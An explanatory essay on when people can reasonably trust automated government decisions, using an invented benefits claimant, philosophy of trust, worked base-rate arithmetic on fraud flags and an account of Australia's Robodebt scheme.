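# Trust in automated decisions: what people need in order to understand and rely on them

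## What does it mean to trust an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person, or that an official or firm makes based largely on the system's output. *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024) lists some public uses, including deciding who is eligible for children's allowances, choosing vacancies for jobseekers, calculating benefits and detecting tax fraud. Lenders and employers use similar systems to decide on loans and job applications. A person often still signs the result, so the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) defines automated decision-making broadly, to include any digital technology that assists a decision.

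An invented case shows who is involved. Dana cleans offices on a contract that gives her eleven hours one week and thirty the next, and she claims a housing benefit that depends on her income. A program at the benefits agency compares the earnings she declared with the figures her employer sent to the tax office, finds a gap and marks her claim as possible fraud. The gap exists only because the employer paid two months' wages on the same day. An official opens the file, sees the mark and stops the payment. Dana learns from a letter that it will not resume until she sends proof.

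Dana is the affected person. She did not choose the program and does not operate it. The official is its user, and the agency that put it into use is the deployer. The developer is whoever built it, perhaps a software company or the agency's own staff. An outside regulator, such as a data protection authority, can set or enforce rules for all of them. Dana's claim is a false positive, meaning that the program marked an honest claimant as a likely fraud. It is not obvious who should answer for this error, because the official can blame the program, the agency can blame the official, and the developer can blame the agency's instructions.

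### Four kinds of system

The type of program that marked Dana's claim determines what anyone could find out about the mark. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems by what they let people do, for instance whether an auditor can inspect the logic or a citizen can contest the result. Systems in four of its five classes could have produced Dana's letter. The remaining class is AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal instead of returning one answer.

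The oldest kind of automated decision follows fixed rules that people wrote. Florida's ACCESS platform, which handles eligibility for public benefits, works this way. Programmers turned the state's policy into software rules, and an inspector can read a rule, compare it with the law and trace how it led to a given result. This is very useful because, as Rystrøm and colleagues report from legal scholarship, these systems have typically failed because rules were coded wrongly or software distorted the policy. Reading the rules has limits, though, because there may be thousands of them and they interact. A clear rule can also do harm in practice. For example, a program that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six consecutive months out of work may exclude women who were on maternity leave. An inspector couldn't tell this from the rule's wording and would need to examine the outcomes as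 well as the code.

A statistical score works differently, because its rule comes out of past records. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a screening tool that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Underneath is a logistic regression, a standard method which gives every item in the record a weight and adds the results up:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

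Here $p$ is the estimated probability of the bad outcome, each $x$ is an item in the record (say, the number of earlier reports about the family) and each $b$ is its weight. If the weight on earlier reports were 0.7, every further report would roughly double the odds, since $e^{0.7}$ is about 2. An auditor can see from the weights which items push a score up, but not whether those items ought to count. The weights come from old case files, so if caseworkers reported poor families more readily than rich ones, the weights will reproduce that bias.

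Other models, such as deep neural networks, learn logic that even experts cannot follow. They too learn from past records, but they combine the items in so many ways that the same detail may help one applicant and hurt another. Amazon trained a program of this kind on ten years of CVs to screen job applicants, then scrapped it because it had learned to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. No single line in the program held the bias, so no one could have found it by reading the code. An inspector can instead examine the training data and test the model's behaviour, for example by feeding in two CVs that differ only in the name of the college and comparing the scores. The organisation that trained the model usually holds both the model and the data, so it can at least let someone run the test.

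The newest kind of system uses a language model to read the file and draft the decision. Nevada's employment agency began working with Google in September 2023 on such a system for appeals over unemployment benefits. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes a process in which the hearing takes place by video, software transcribes it, and the model compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law. The model then drafts a decision, which an official called the appeals referee must verify. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the agency connected an existing Google model to a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, from which the model retrieves passages before it writes.

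Under that arrangement, the agency can inspect the transcript, the database, the draft and its own test results, but not how Google trained the underlying model. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that in testing, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and did not draw on all the documents in an appeal. The agency's director said his staff had fixed both problems. A referee can catch errors like these because a draft ruling gives reasons and its citations can be checked. But the reasons in the draft may not be what produced the outcome. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a language model's account of a decision is not guaranteed to match its actual basis, and that fluent prose can make the account look authoritative anyway.

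All this concerns what someone with access and training could inspect. Dana has neither, so even the six-month rule is as opaque to her as a neural network would be. An agency may keep its rules secret so that fraudsters cannot work around them, and a developer may treat its model as a trade secret.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Dana relies on her benefit when she pays her rent on the assumption that it will arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* follows the philosopher Richard Holton in saying that to rely on something is to plan on its happening, which a person can do while doubting that it will. Reliance is easy to count because it shows in what people do. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) mentions one measure in use, the share of a user's decisions that agree with the system's answer.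 If the official in Dana's case follows the program 95 times in 100, she might trust it, but she might also be short of time or under orders. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) also separates trust from observed reliance.

Trust is reliance plus something else, and most of the philosophical argument is about what that something is. Part of it is vulnerability. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) restates a definition that AI researchers often borrow from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in which trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can oversee or control it. Monitoring the other party can reduce the risk up to a point, but someone who checks every step is no longer trusting it.

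Annette Baier, whose work began much of the modern discussion, observed that people feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks. She thought the difference lay in goodwill, because we trust people when we count on them to act out of care for us. That is a demanding standard for a stranger, and even more so for a benefits agency, but other accounts are less demanding. Margaret Urban Walker separates expecting that someone *will* do something from expecting it *of* them, in the sense that they should. Katherine Hawley holds that to trust someone is to believe that they have a commitment to do something and that they will do it, whatever their motive. Hawley's account has critics too, but it fits public bodies well. An agency that administers a benefit under a statute has a commitment to pay those who qualify, and Dana can hold it to that without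 believing that anyone there cares about her. Whether a computer program could itself keep or break a commitment is disputed.

Trust is an attitude a person holds, while trustworthiness is a property of whatever they trust. A trustworthy person is both competent and willing to do what they are trusted to do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) proposes a less demanding standard for software, under which an AI model is trustworthy with respect to a "contract", or stated expected behaviour, if it is capable of keeping to it. Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other. An agency may run a sound program that the public distrusts, or a bad one that nobody has thought to question.

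The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone or something that really is trustworthy. A person can have excellent evidence and still be wrong, or be right by luck. Trust is fully warranted when it is both justified and well-grounded.

Jacovi and Miller test whether trust is warranted by imagining that the system gets worse and asking whether the person's trust would fall. If it would, the trust is warranted. If not, the trust depends on something other than how well the system works. Suppose Dana trusts the decision because the letter has a crest and a case number on it. Her trust is unwarranted even if the program is good, because the letters would look the same if the program were broken. If she instead trusts it because outside examiners publish its error rate each year, her trust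 is warranted, because a worse program would get a worse figure and she would trust it less. This assumes that the examiners do their job, which is a separate thing to trust.

### Trust to do what, and trust in whom

Trust is normally a relation with three parts, which the political theorist Russell Hardin wrote as "A trusts B to do X". Dana might trust the agency to keep her bank details private but not to get her earnings right. The question "Do you trust the system?" has no good answer because it leaves out what the system is trusted to do. Jacovi and Miller argue that talk of trust in AI likewise means little until somebody states the contract, meaning what the AI is expected to do.

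X needs to be specified carefully, because the most quotable figure about a system often measures something the affected person does not care about. Jacovi and Miller imagine a program that does no better overall than a coin toss but is right more often on some recognisable kinds of case. Suppose it is right on 80 per cent of claims from people with steady wages and 20 per cent of claims from people with irregular ones, with equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is 50 per cent. Someone who knows the pattern can make good use of the program because she knows when to believe it, which she could not tell from the average alone. Dana works irregular hours, so the figure that matters to her is the 20 per cent.

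Nevada's contract with Google shows the same gap in a real system. It set a success rate of 90 per cent, measured by how often state workers judged the rulings correct. That gives the agency a definite standard to hold the developer to. But the claimant needs the ruling in her own appeal to be correct, and for that she depends on the referee to notice if the draft is wrong.

B can vary too. Dana could trust the software to sort claims correctly. She could trust the agency, which uses the software, to repair its mistakes and to treat the mark as a reason to look again. Or she could trust the arrangements that check both, such as regulators, auditors and courts, to find faults and force corrections. Lahusen and colleagues make a similar division between the application, the administrative practice around it and the regulatory framework. Bareis (2024), in *The trustification of AI*, instead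 separates the AI as its user meets it, the network of people and companies behind it, and the governance that regulates them. Developers fit more naturally into Bareis's scheme, but Dana deals only with the agency, so for her the developer is mostly the agency's responsibility.

A person can have one of these kinds of trust without the others. Dana may think the program is rubbish and still trust the agency to catch its errors, or she may trust neither and still have faith in the appeal tribunal. *Conditional Values* (2026) treats trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in government regulators as separate things. It describes two opposite reasons for welcoming AI. Some people trust institutions to steer it, while others think the institutions are corrupt and imagine a machine would be less so. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues that people never trust an AI system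 alone, only the whole set of institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms around it. That may well describe how people feel, but it still helps to consider each part separately, because the parts have different jobs and can fail independently.

### Why the affected person is not a user

Much research on trust in AI concerns users, the people who receive a system's advice and decide what to do with it. Their practical aim is calibration, which means matching how much they rely on the system to how reliable it is in each case. The official who handles Dana's claim is one such user. She sees hundreds of marked claims, can learn which kinds tend to turn out to be fine, and can overrule the program when a mark looks unreasonable. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) observes that caseworkers were the direct users of the earlier algorithms in benefits administration,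 and that researchers paid less attention to whether the people seeking benefits trusted those algorithms.

Dana sees only her own decision, so she cannot compare it with others, and she cannot ignore the output. She also runs a different risk. In Jacovi and Miller's credit-scoring example, the loan officer fears that the borrower will default, while the applicant fears being refused a loan she deserves or charged a higher rate for it. They extend their account of trust to applicants only "if they have a choice as to whether to use the AI model". Loan applicants may have a choice, if another bank decides differently. Applicants for a public benefit generally do not, because, as Lahusen and colleagues note, public authorities are the sole providers of their services and their decisions are binding. Nevada does not require claimants' consent before the model handles their appeals. State senator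 Dina Neal asked, "Where does the Nevada citizen fit inside of that relationship?", as reported in *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (Arab Times, March 2026).

This fits awkwardly with the definitions above. If trust is *willingness* to be vulnerable, it is not clear what Dana's willingness amounts to when she is vulnerable either way. People can be forced to rely on those they distrust. A user who distrusts a tool can stop using it, but Dana depends for her rent on the agency, the program and everyone who checks them, whether or not she trusts them. She can still control how guarded she is. She can keep every payslip, ask to see the file, and find an adviser before she answers the letter.

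## When is it reasonable to trust an automated decision?

How cautious Dana should be depends on whether the program that marked her claim, or anything else involved in the decision, deserves her trust. Many philosophers doubt that a program can deserve trust at all.

### Can a machine deserve trust?

Doubt about whether machines can be trusted usually starts from the contrast between a friend who betrays us and an alarm clock that disappoints us. Baier observes in *Trust and Antitrust* that people often keep relying on others they no longer trust. After a poisoning scare, for example, shoppers may still have to buy food at the local shop, but they now rely on poisoners' fear of the new security guard, where before they relied on other people's goodwill.

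Sceptics argue that a computer program, like an alarm clock, can disappoint people but cannot betray them, because it has no will and so cannot have goodwill. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sets out this argument and tries to answer it. One reply is that people now depend so heavily on AI systems, for navigation, diagnosis and loans, that "mere reliance" no longer describes the relation. Chen admits that this reply doesn't work by itself, since people are also at the mercy of tornadoes and don't resent them. A better reply is that a program has purposes derived from the people who designed and use it, and those purposes may justify expecting things *of* it. But if the purposes come from people, it seems natural to hold those people to them. Dana's complaint that somebody ought to have done better makes most sense against the people who chose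 the program's purpose and put it to work.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think sceptics are wrong to require goodwill or good character of a trustworthy machine, since whether a self-driving car is trustworthy depends on neither. Hawley's theory, on which trustworthiness is a matter of keeping commitments, seems more promising for machines, because a machine's design could supply the commitments. Simion and Kelp object that a cancer-detecting program could have a design that leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It would meet every commitment its design supplies, yet nobody should trust it. One could reply that any cancer detector has a commitment to find simple tumours because of the kind of thing it is. But then the commitment can't come from the design, since particular products have design plans and the general kind has none.

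Simion and Kelp replace commitments with obligations that come from a thing's function. A thing can have a function because its designer meant it to do something, or because things of its type have done something useful in the past, which helps explain why they still exist. Nobody designed hearts, for example, but a heart that doesn't pump blood is still malfunctioning. Where design and past success conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to past success. Cancer detectors still exist because they find tumours, so a detector that misses simple ones fails its obligations however well it follows its design. An AI system is then trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to meet the obligations its functions create. These vary with the type of system. A credit-scoring system is plausibly obliged to explain its decisions, because applicants need to know why a lender refused them if they are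 to improve their score, but a diagnostic system may not be, because most patients would understand little of even a full explanation.

This account explains why one standard doesn't fit every system, but it's less clear that it protects Dana. Benefits agencies may keep using programs that flag fraud because the programs catch fraud, but also because they cut spending, which a program can do by stopping payments to honest people who then give up. If agencies keep the programs because they cut spending, a program that does so by driving away honest claimants seems to be functioning properly. Simion and Kelp could answer that the function depends on a benefit, and that driving away honest claimants is no benefit. But somebody still has to decide whose benefit counts, and the statute that created Dana's entitlement might settle that question where the history of the technology won't.

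A simpler solution is to drop the word "trust" and speak only of reliance. Simion and Kelp mention Mark Ryan, who holds this view and thinks that no account of trust applies to AI. The case for this is stronger than it may sound. Even if engineers could give the program at Dana's agency a conscience, the official looking at the mark would still not know whether it was correct, since a conscientious adviser can be wrong about wages. She needs the program to be right consistently, including in circumstances slightly different from those it has handled before, and she needs to know how likely it is to be right in each case. If the mark came with a note giving a 15 per cent chance of fraud, most officials would presumably check before they stopped anything.

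That is good advice for the official, but a figure like this helps only someone who can act on it, and Dana cannot overrule the program. The figure also has to be accurate, which is hard to establish in fraud work because an agency learns the truth only about claims it investigates. No figure about the program covers what the agency does next, and an agency with a very well-calibrated program could still stop the payment every time a 15 per cent mark came up.

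It may therefore make more sense to ask whether the program and the agency together deserve trust. Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, treat an AI system as complex, distributed and embedded in an institution. They see a dilemma in earlier theories, which either reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents, so that talk of trustworthy AI is nonsense, or reduce it to reliability, so that any good tool qualifies. Their account covers only systems that help decide whether a person qualifies for beneficial or harmful treatment, as in Dana's case. Such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence of both. One morally important fact about Dana is that she can't pay her rent if the payment stops. The program may have no record of that, but the official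 could ask about it, and the agency could require the official to do so, so the system as a whole can respond to that fact even if the software doesn't.

Nickel reaches a similar view in *Trust in engineering*, using the example of a driver who relies directly on a bridge and indirectly trusts its engineers. His evidence is whom people blame after a failure. When the Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907 and killed dozens of workers, people lost confidence in its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, and in engineers more widely. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the bridge failure in Genoa, the distrust seems to have fallen on companies and government overseers, either alongside engineers or instead of them. More parties now share responsibility for a technology than used to. This picture is realistic, but it has a danger for Dana, because each extra party is one more that the others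 can blame. If she is to trust "the whole system", some part of it has to answer to her when it fails, and the agency is the natural choice because it made the decision.

In *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Moral Dimension in human-AI Interactions* (2025), Donati rejects both the view that trust in autonomous systems is simply misplaced and the use of "genuine" trust as the framework for them, arguing that dealing with such systems is morally more complex than relying on an inanimate object. That seems true of Dana's letter, but the institutional view can explain why without giving the program any special standing. The letter is morally complex because it was sent by an agency with a duty to her.

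### What turns on the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about the word "trust". All sides agree that people should neither trust nor rely on an incompetent program, so they all want to see the test results. They disagree about what else to ask for. If only reliability matters, an agency has done enough once its program's error rates are low and it reports them honestly. If trust should rest on the institution, people also need to know what the agency does with a mark, whether it has any reason to find out that a mark was wrong, and what it does when it finds out.

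The choice of words can also affect who gets the blame. If everyone talks as though Dana trusted the program, the blame falls on the program, which can't apologise or pay her arrears. Talk of trust can also mislead developers, because they can make people more trusting without improving anything. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

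Dana depends on both the program and the agency, so she needs the program to be reliable and the agency to keep its commitments. We can say what evidence would bear on each without settling whether machines can be trustworthy.

### What evidence could Dana use?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, distinguishes attitudes of trust, which pollsters can measure easily, from judgements about who is trustworthy, which are harder to make but more useful. In a 2007 British poll, 90 per cent of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18 per cent said the same of journalists. The first figure doesn't much help a patient decide whether to trust a particular doctor. Similarly, a survey in which most claimants trusted the agency's program would be evidence of their attitudes, not of whether the program was trustworthy. O'Neill thinks good evidence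 of trustworthiness is scarce because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to deceive anyone.

REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, quotes O'Neill's advice to look instead for "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters". For Dana, competence means the program and the official can tell fraud from an employer's payroll mistakes. Reliability means they do so every time, including on a busy Friday or after a software update. Honesty applies only to the agency, because a program can't make promises or admit mistakes. An honest agency publishes the errors it knows about as well as its successes.

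Dana can't inspect any of this for herself. O'Neill says that people who lack expertise can use indirect evidence, just as a shopper who knows little about computers can go by the specification, brand and guarantee. Audits and other forms of accountability are supposed to provide such evidence about institutions, but O'Neill thinks many of them fail because ordinary people can't use what they produce. Full reports are long and technical, and producing a simple ranking requires doubtful assumptions. A school league table, for example, may treat passes in all subjects as equivalent.

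Jacovi and colleagues divide the grounds for trusting an AI model into intrinsic ones, which lie in how the model reasons, and extrinsic ones, which lie in how it behaves. Similarly, they say, a patient might trust a doctor because the doctor cites respectable studies or has a long record of correct diagnoses. To have intrinsic grounds, a person must understand how the model actually reaches its results and, even if the model is very simple, must already have some idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like.

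Even if Dana knows nothing about statistics, she can use what she knows about her own wages to judge the program's mark. If the agency told her that the program compares each month's declared earnings with the same month's tax figures, she would see that two months' wages paid on one day could cause a false alarm. She would then have a good reason to distrust the mark, which is at least as useful to her as a good reason to trust it. She couldn't check the mark this way if it came from a neural network that combined three hundred items in her file.

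For trust to be reasonable on extrinsic grounds, both the model and its evaluation must be good. Jacovi and colleagues describe three ways to evaluate a model. An expert can examine it on other people's behalf, although the expert may not be vulnerable to its decisions, and laypeople must then judge whether to trust the expert. The deployer can study how it performs on real cases once it is in use. Or a tester can assemble a set of cases with known answers. These cases only approximate real ones, but the tester can choose them to check a particular promise, such as that the model works as well for people on irregular wages as for people on salaries. With either kind of data, the recorded answers must be correct, the cases must resemble those the model will be used on, conditions must not have changed much since the data were collected, and the measure must match the promise.

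Most of these conditions are hard to satisfy in fraud detection. An agency that investigates only the claims its program marks learns very little about fraud among the rest. Its records of the marked claims may also be wrong. If Dana gave up and never sent her payslips, the agency might record her claim as fraud and count it as a success for the program.

That leaves motivation, which O'Neill adds to the list in her lecture. Hardin's account of trust is useful because it does not require goodwill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hardin holds that trustworthy people have their own interest in maintaining a relationship, so they make the other person's interests part of theirs. He calls this encapsulated interest. A fishmonger who wants a regular customer back next week has a reason not to sell her bad fish. Dana's agency has no such reason, because she can't take her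 claim elsewhere and the agency spends less if she goes away. A bank does want good borrowers, but it rarely finds out that someone it refused would have repaid the loan. In both cases the motivation has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator's fine or a minister who must answer for mistakes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates a weakness of such incentives in an objection to Hardin. It describes a hypothetical employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes having them around to fantasise about. He looks after enough of their interests to keep them there but ignores one they would care about very much if they knew. He is reliable, but they would not call him trustworthy. An agency can be reliable in the same partial way. If it pays a penalty each time a tribunal reverses one of its decisions, it has a reason to care about claimants who appeal but not about those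 who give up.

Baier suggested that trust is morally decent only if it could survive each side's knowing what the other is relying on, a test that the employer would fail. Suppose Dana's agency relies on claimants not knowing that they can appeal, or being too frightened to call. If claimants found that out, the arrangement would start to break down. An agency that relies on its officials' pride in getting claims right could say so openly and lose nothing. Baier accepted that some fear is proper in policing and some secrecy in national security, so an agency could perhaps keep the details of its fraud checks secret, but that would hardly justify concealing how often the checks go wrong. She also admitted that her test covers only one relationship between two parties at a time, not the network around it, so an agency could pass the test and still depend on a developer that would fail it.

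### A program that is right 94.95 per cent of the time

An agency is most likely to offer its program's overall accuracy as evidence of competence. An example shows why that figure is of little use to someone in Dana's position. Suppose that 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1 per cent of them commit fraud. The program flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claimants and 5 per cent of the honest ones.

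| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest claimants | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The program is right about 900 frauds and 94,050 honest claimants, or 94.95 per cent of everyone. But only about 15 per cent of the people it flags are frauds (900 of 5,850). The other 4,950 are honest, like Dana.

This happens because honest claimants outnumber frauds by 99 to 1, so that even a small percentage of them is a lot of people. The effect is easiest to see in odds. Before the program runs, the odds that a given claimant is a fraud are 1 to 99. A fraud is 18 times as likely as an honest claimant to get a flag (90 per cent against 5 per cent), so a flag multiplies the odds by 18:

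$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{0.90}{0.05}=\frac{18}{99}=\frac{2}{11}$$

Of every 13 people the program flags, two have committed fraud and 11 are honest. For even half the flags to be right, the program would have to flag only about 0.9 per cent of honest claimants instead of 5 per cent.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this because it is an average over everybody, and nearly all of the correct results belong to people the program did not flag. Those people can be confident in their result, since 99.9 per cent of unflagged claimants are honest. A program that never flagged anyone would be useless, yet it would be right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 94.95 per cent for this one.

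The flags are still useful. If officials picked 5,850 claims at random, they would expect to find about 59 frauds, but with the program's help they find 900. Whether the program is trustworthy therefore depends on what Jacovi and colleagues call the contract, meaning the behaviour that people expect from it. The program does well if people expect it to pick out claims that deserve a second look, but if they expect it to identify frauds, more than five in six of its flags are wrong.

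The agency's response to a flag should depend on the same odds. If it stops every flagged payment at once, it stops eleven honest people's payments for every two frauds. That policy makes sense only if the good done by stopping one fraud is at least five and a half times the harm done by stopping one honest person's payment, which is hard to believe when the benefit pays the rent. Phoning the employer first would do an honest claimant almost no harm, and a 15 per cent chance of fraud is ample reason to call.

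The 15 per cent is an average, and the figure for claimants like Dana could be much lower. Suppose 10,000 of the claimants have irregular wages and 1 per cent of them commit fraud, the same rate as everyone else. If the program catches 90 per cent of those frauds but also flags 20 per cent of the honest people in the group, it flags 90 frauds and 1,980 honest claimants, so only about 4 per cent of its flags in that group are right. The numbers in the table would all stay the same if the program flagged about 3.3 per cent of honest claimants with regular wages. An agency could therefore publish an accurate table without showing Dana that flags on claims like hers are much less reliable than average.

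Dana might not be better off without the program, because officials make mistakes too. Suppose that before the program arrived, officials read every claim and suspected 60 per cent of the frauds and 2 per cent of the honest claimants. They would have flagged 600 frauds and 1,980 honest people, so about 23 per cent of their suspicions would have been right. Honest claimants would have been safer under the officials, but 400 frauds would have got through instead of 100. Now suppose that the officials suspected 10 per cent of honest claimants. They would have flagged 9,900 of them, and fewer than 6 per cent of their suspicions would have been right. In that case, the program would catch more frauds and flag fewer honest people. An agency that never measured its officials' errors can't know whether the program flags more or fewer honest claimants than they did.

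The comparison also has to cover how errors are distributed and what happens once fraud is suspected, as well as the number of errors. Officials' mistakes tend to vary from one official to the next, and a different official might have known that Dana's employer pays late. A program repeats the same mistake for everyone whose employer pays that way, which is worse for those people but makes the mistake easier to find and correct once somebody looks for it. If an official used to make a telephone call when they suspected fraud and the agency now stops the payment, it has changed its response as well as its method of spotting fraud, so it should compare the whole old procedure with the whole new one.

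### Four conditions

Chen describes the sceptical view that people should distrust AI systems by default, especially if they belong to groups that institutions have already treated as untrustworthy. Distrust is a sensible starting point for Dana, as long as evidence can change her mind. She could reasonably trust a decision like the one in her letter if four conditions held, and she or someone acting for her could test each of them.

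Dana should be able to find out how often the system is wrong about people like her. For each relevant group of claimants, the agency would need to publish the share of its flags that turn out to be correct and the share of honest claimants that it flags. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough. The agency would also have to investigate a random sample of all claims, including unflagged ones, because otherwise it can't know how much fraud there is or how much the program misses. Choosing the groups takes some judgement, since Dana belongs to many, and if the agency divided claimants too finely, each group would be too small to give a meaningful rate. It makes sense to separate groups for which there is some reason to expect more errors, such as irregular earners in any program that compares incomes across time. Australia found this with Robodebt, a scheme that calculated benefit debts from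 averaged annual income.

The agency should have a reason to care about its errors, including those nobody complains about. One can test this by following a wrongly flagged case through the agency to see what the consequences are and who bears them. If managers get credit for every payment they stop and the agency loses nothing when it has to restore one, it has a reason to produce errors. A legal duty, a budget that has to pay for mistakes or a strong professional culture could each provide a better motive. What the incentive measures also matters because, as O'Neill warns, a badly chosen target can make an institution less trustworthy.

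People also have to be able to find the errors. Dana can spot the error in her own case only if the letter tells her that a program flagged her claim and which earnings figures it compared. Many claimants won't reply to such a letter, so an outsider, such as an auditor, also needs to look for errors. With the error rates in the worked example, the program should produce about 4,950 false flags. If the agency's records contain only 200 corrections, either the program is much better than its tests suggested or several thousand honest people have wrong decisions that were never corrected. An inspector could also submit invented claims that are honest but awkward, such as one with two months' wages paid on one day, and see whether anyone catches any false flags.

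Finally, Dana should have a remedy that reaches her in time. Someone must have the power to reverse the decision, and the agency must pay what it owes before the harm becomes permanent. Her rent is due every month, so if her landlord evicts her in the third month and the agency admits its mistake in the sixth, repaying her won't get her flat back. The relevant facts are how long a correction takes, how often people who ask for one get it, and whether the payment continues in the meantime. A good remedy can make up for a fairly high error rate, because a false flag that Dana can clear with one phone call does her little harm. But if there is no remedy, a low error rate doesn't help the people whose cases the system gets wrong.

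## What went wrong in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair?

Dana's payment stopped because two sets of wage figures didn't match. The same kind of mismatch set off Robodebt, a largely automated scheme through which the Australian government tried to recover overpaid benefits from July 2015 to November 2019. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each.

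### How income averaging created debts

Australia pays benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records gave only a total for a longer period, often the whole year. Robodebt estimated fortnightly earnings by spreading that total evenly across the period.

Suppose a warehouse packer earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. She claims benefit only while she is out of work, and truthfully reports that she has no income. The tax office has her down for A$26,000. Divided by 26, that comes to A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. To keep the sums simple, say the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. On the averaged figures, the agency has overpaid her in all 13 of the fortnights when she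 claimed:

$$13\times 0.5\times(1000-200)=5200$$

She now has a debt of A$5,200, though she was entitled to every dollar she received. The tax figure and the division were correct, but it was wrong to assume that she had earned the same amount all year.

She would get a false debt even if she had claimed all year and reported everything correctly. Earnings of A$2,000 would have reduced her benefit to zero in each working fortnight, so she would have received A$600 only in the other 13, or A$7,800 in total. Averaging gives her A$200 in each of 26 fortnights, or A$5,200, leaving a debt of A$2,600. This happens because a benefit can't fall below zero. Under these rules it reaches zero at earnings of A$1,400, so the other A$600 she earns in a working fortnight doesn't reduce it further. Averaging counts that A$600 in a fortnight when she didn't work, where it reduces her benefit.

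Income averaging works for people with steady earnings, but they are not the people most likely to move on and off benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later royal commission, makes this point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Averaging was unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

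### How the burden of proof moved

A gap between two records is a good reason to ask questions, but under Robodebt the agency left the claimant to answer them. If she didn't reply or couldn't produce the pay records, the agency calculated a debt from the averaged figure.

The packer would need payslips from a job that had ended, perhaps years earlier, with an employer that might no longer exist. She would also need to show that she had earned nothing in the other fortnights, for which there would be no payslips. The agency had legal powers to get this information from the employer, but using them would have taken an official's time on every case, and much of the saving came from leaving this work to claimants.

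Some people first learned of the problem when the benefits agency took money from their bank accounts. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that the agency took A$11,500 without warning from Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, in 2017. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commission wrote that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

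### Why warnings and rulings didn't stop it

Many people noticed the fault. In *Royal commission blows lid on robodebt*, the member of parliament Andrew Wilkie (2023) says he raised the alarm in public, with the Ombudsman and with ministers as early as 2016. Claimants also challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and Community Legal Centres Australia mentions numerous decisions in which the tribunal's first tier rejected averaging. The scheme still continued until 2019.

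Each of these rulings settled only one person's debt. The first tier didn't publish its decisions, and they didn't bind the agency in anyone else's case, so one claimant's win did little to help the next. The department could have appealed to the higher tier, but it would have risked a public ruling against the method itself. Giving up one debt at a time was much cheaper, since most people never appealed.

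Officials also misled people responsible for checking the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, from its March 2026 report, describes two cases. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at the department that ran the scheme, intentionally misled social services department officers in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, during the Ombudsman's investigation. In 2018 the head of the department that ran the scheme raised concerns with the department's chief counsel about whether the scheme was lawful, but it ran for another year.

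In 2020 the government settled a class action, reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, and apologised. The royal commission under Catherine Holmes reported on 7 July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income calculation rules of the Social Security Act, according to the summary in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024). The catalogue entry for Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) lists the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner as checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing. The law blog barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) describes the report as scathing about the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

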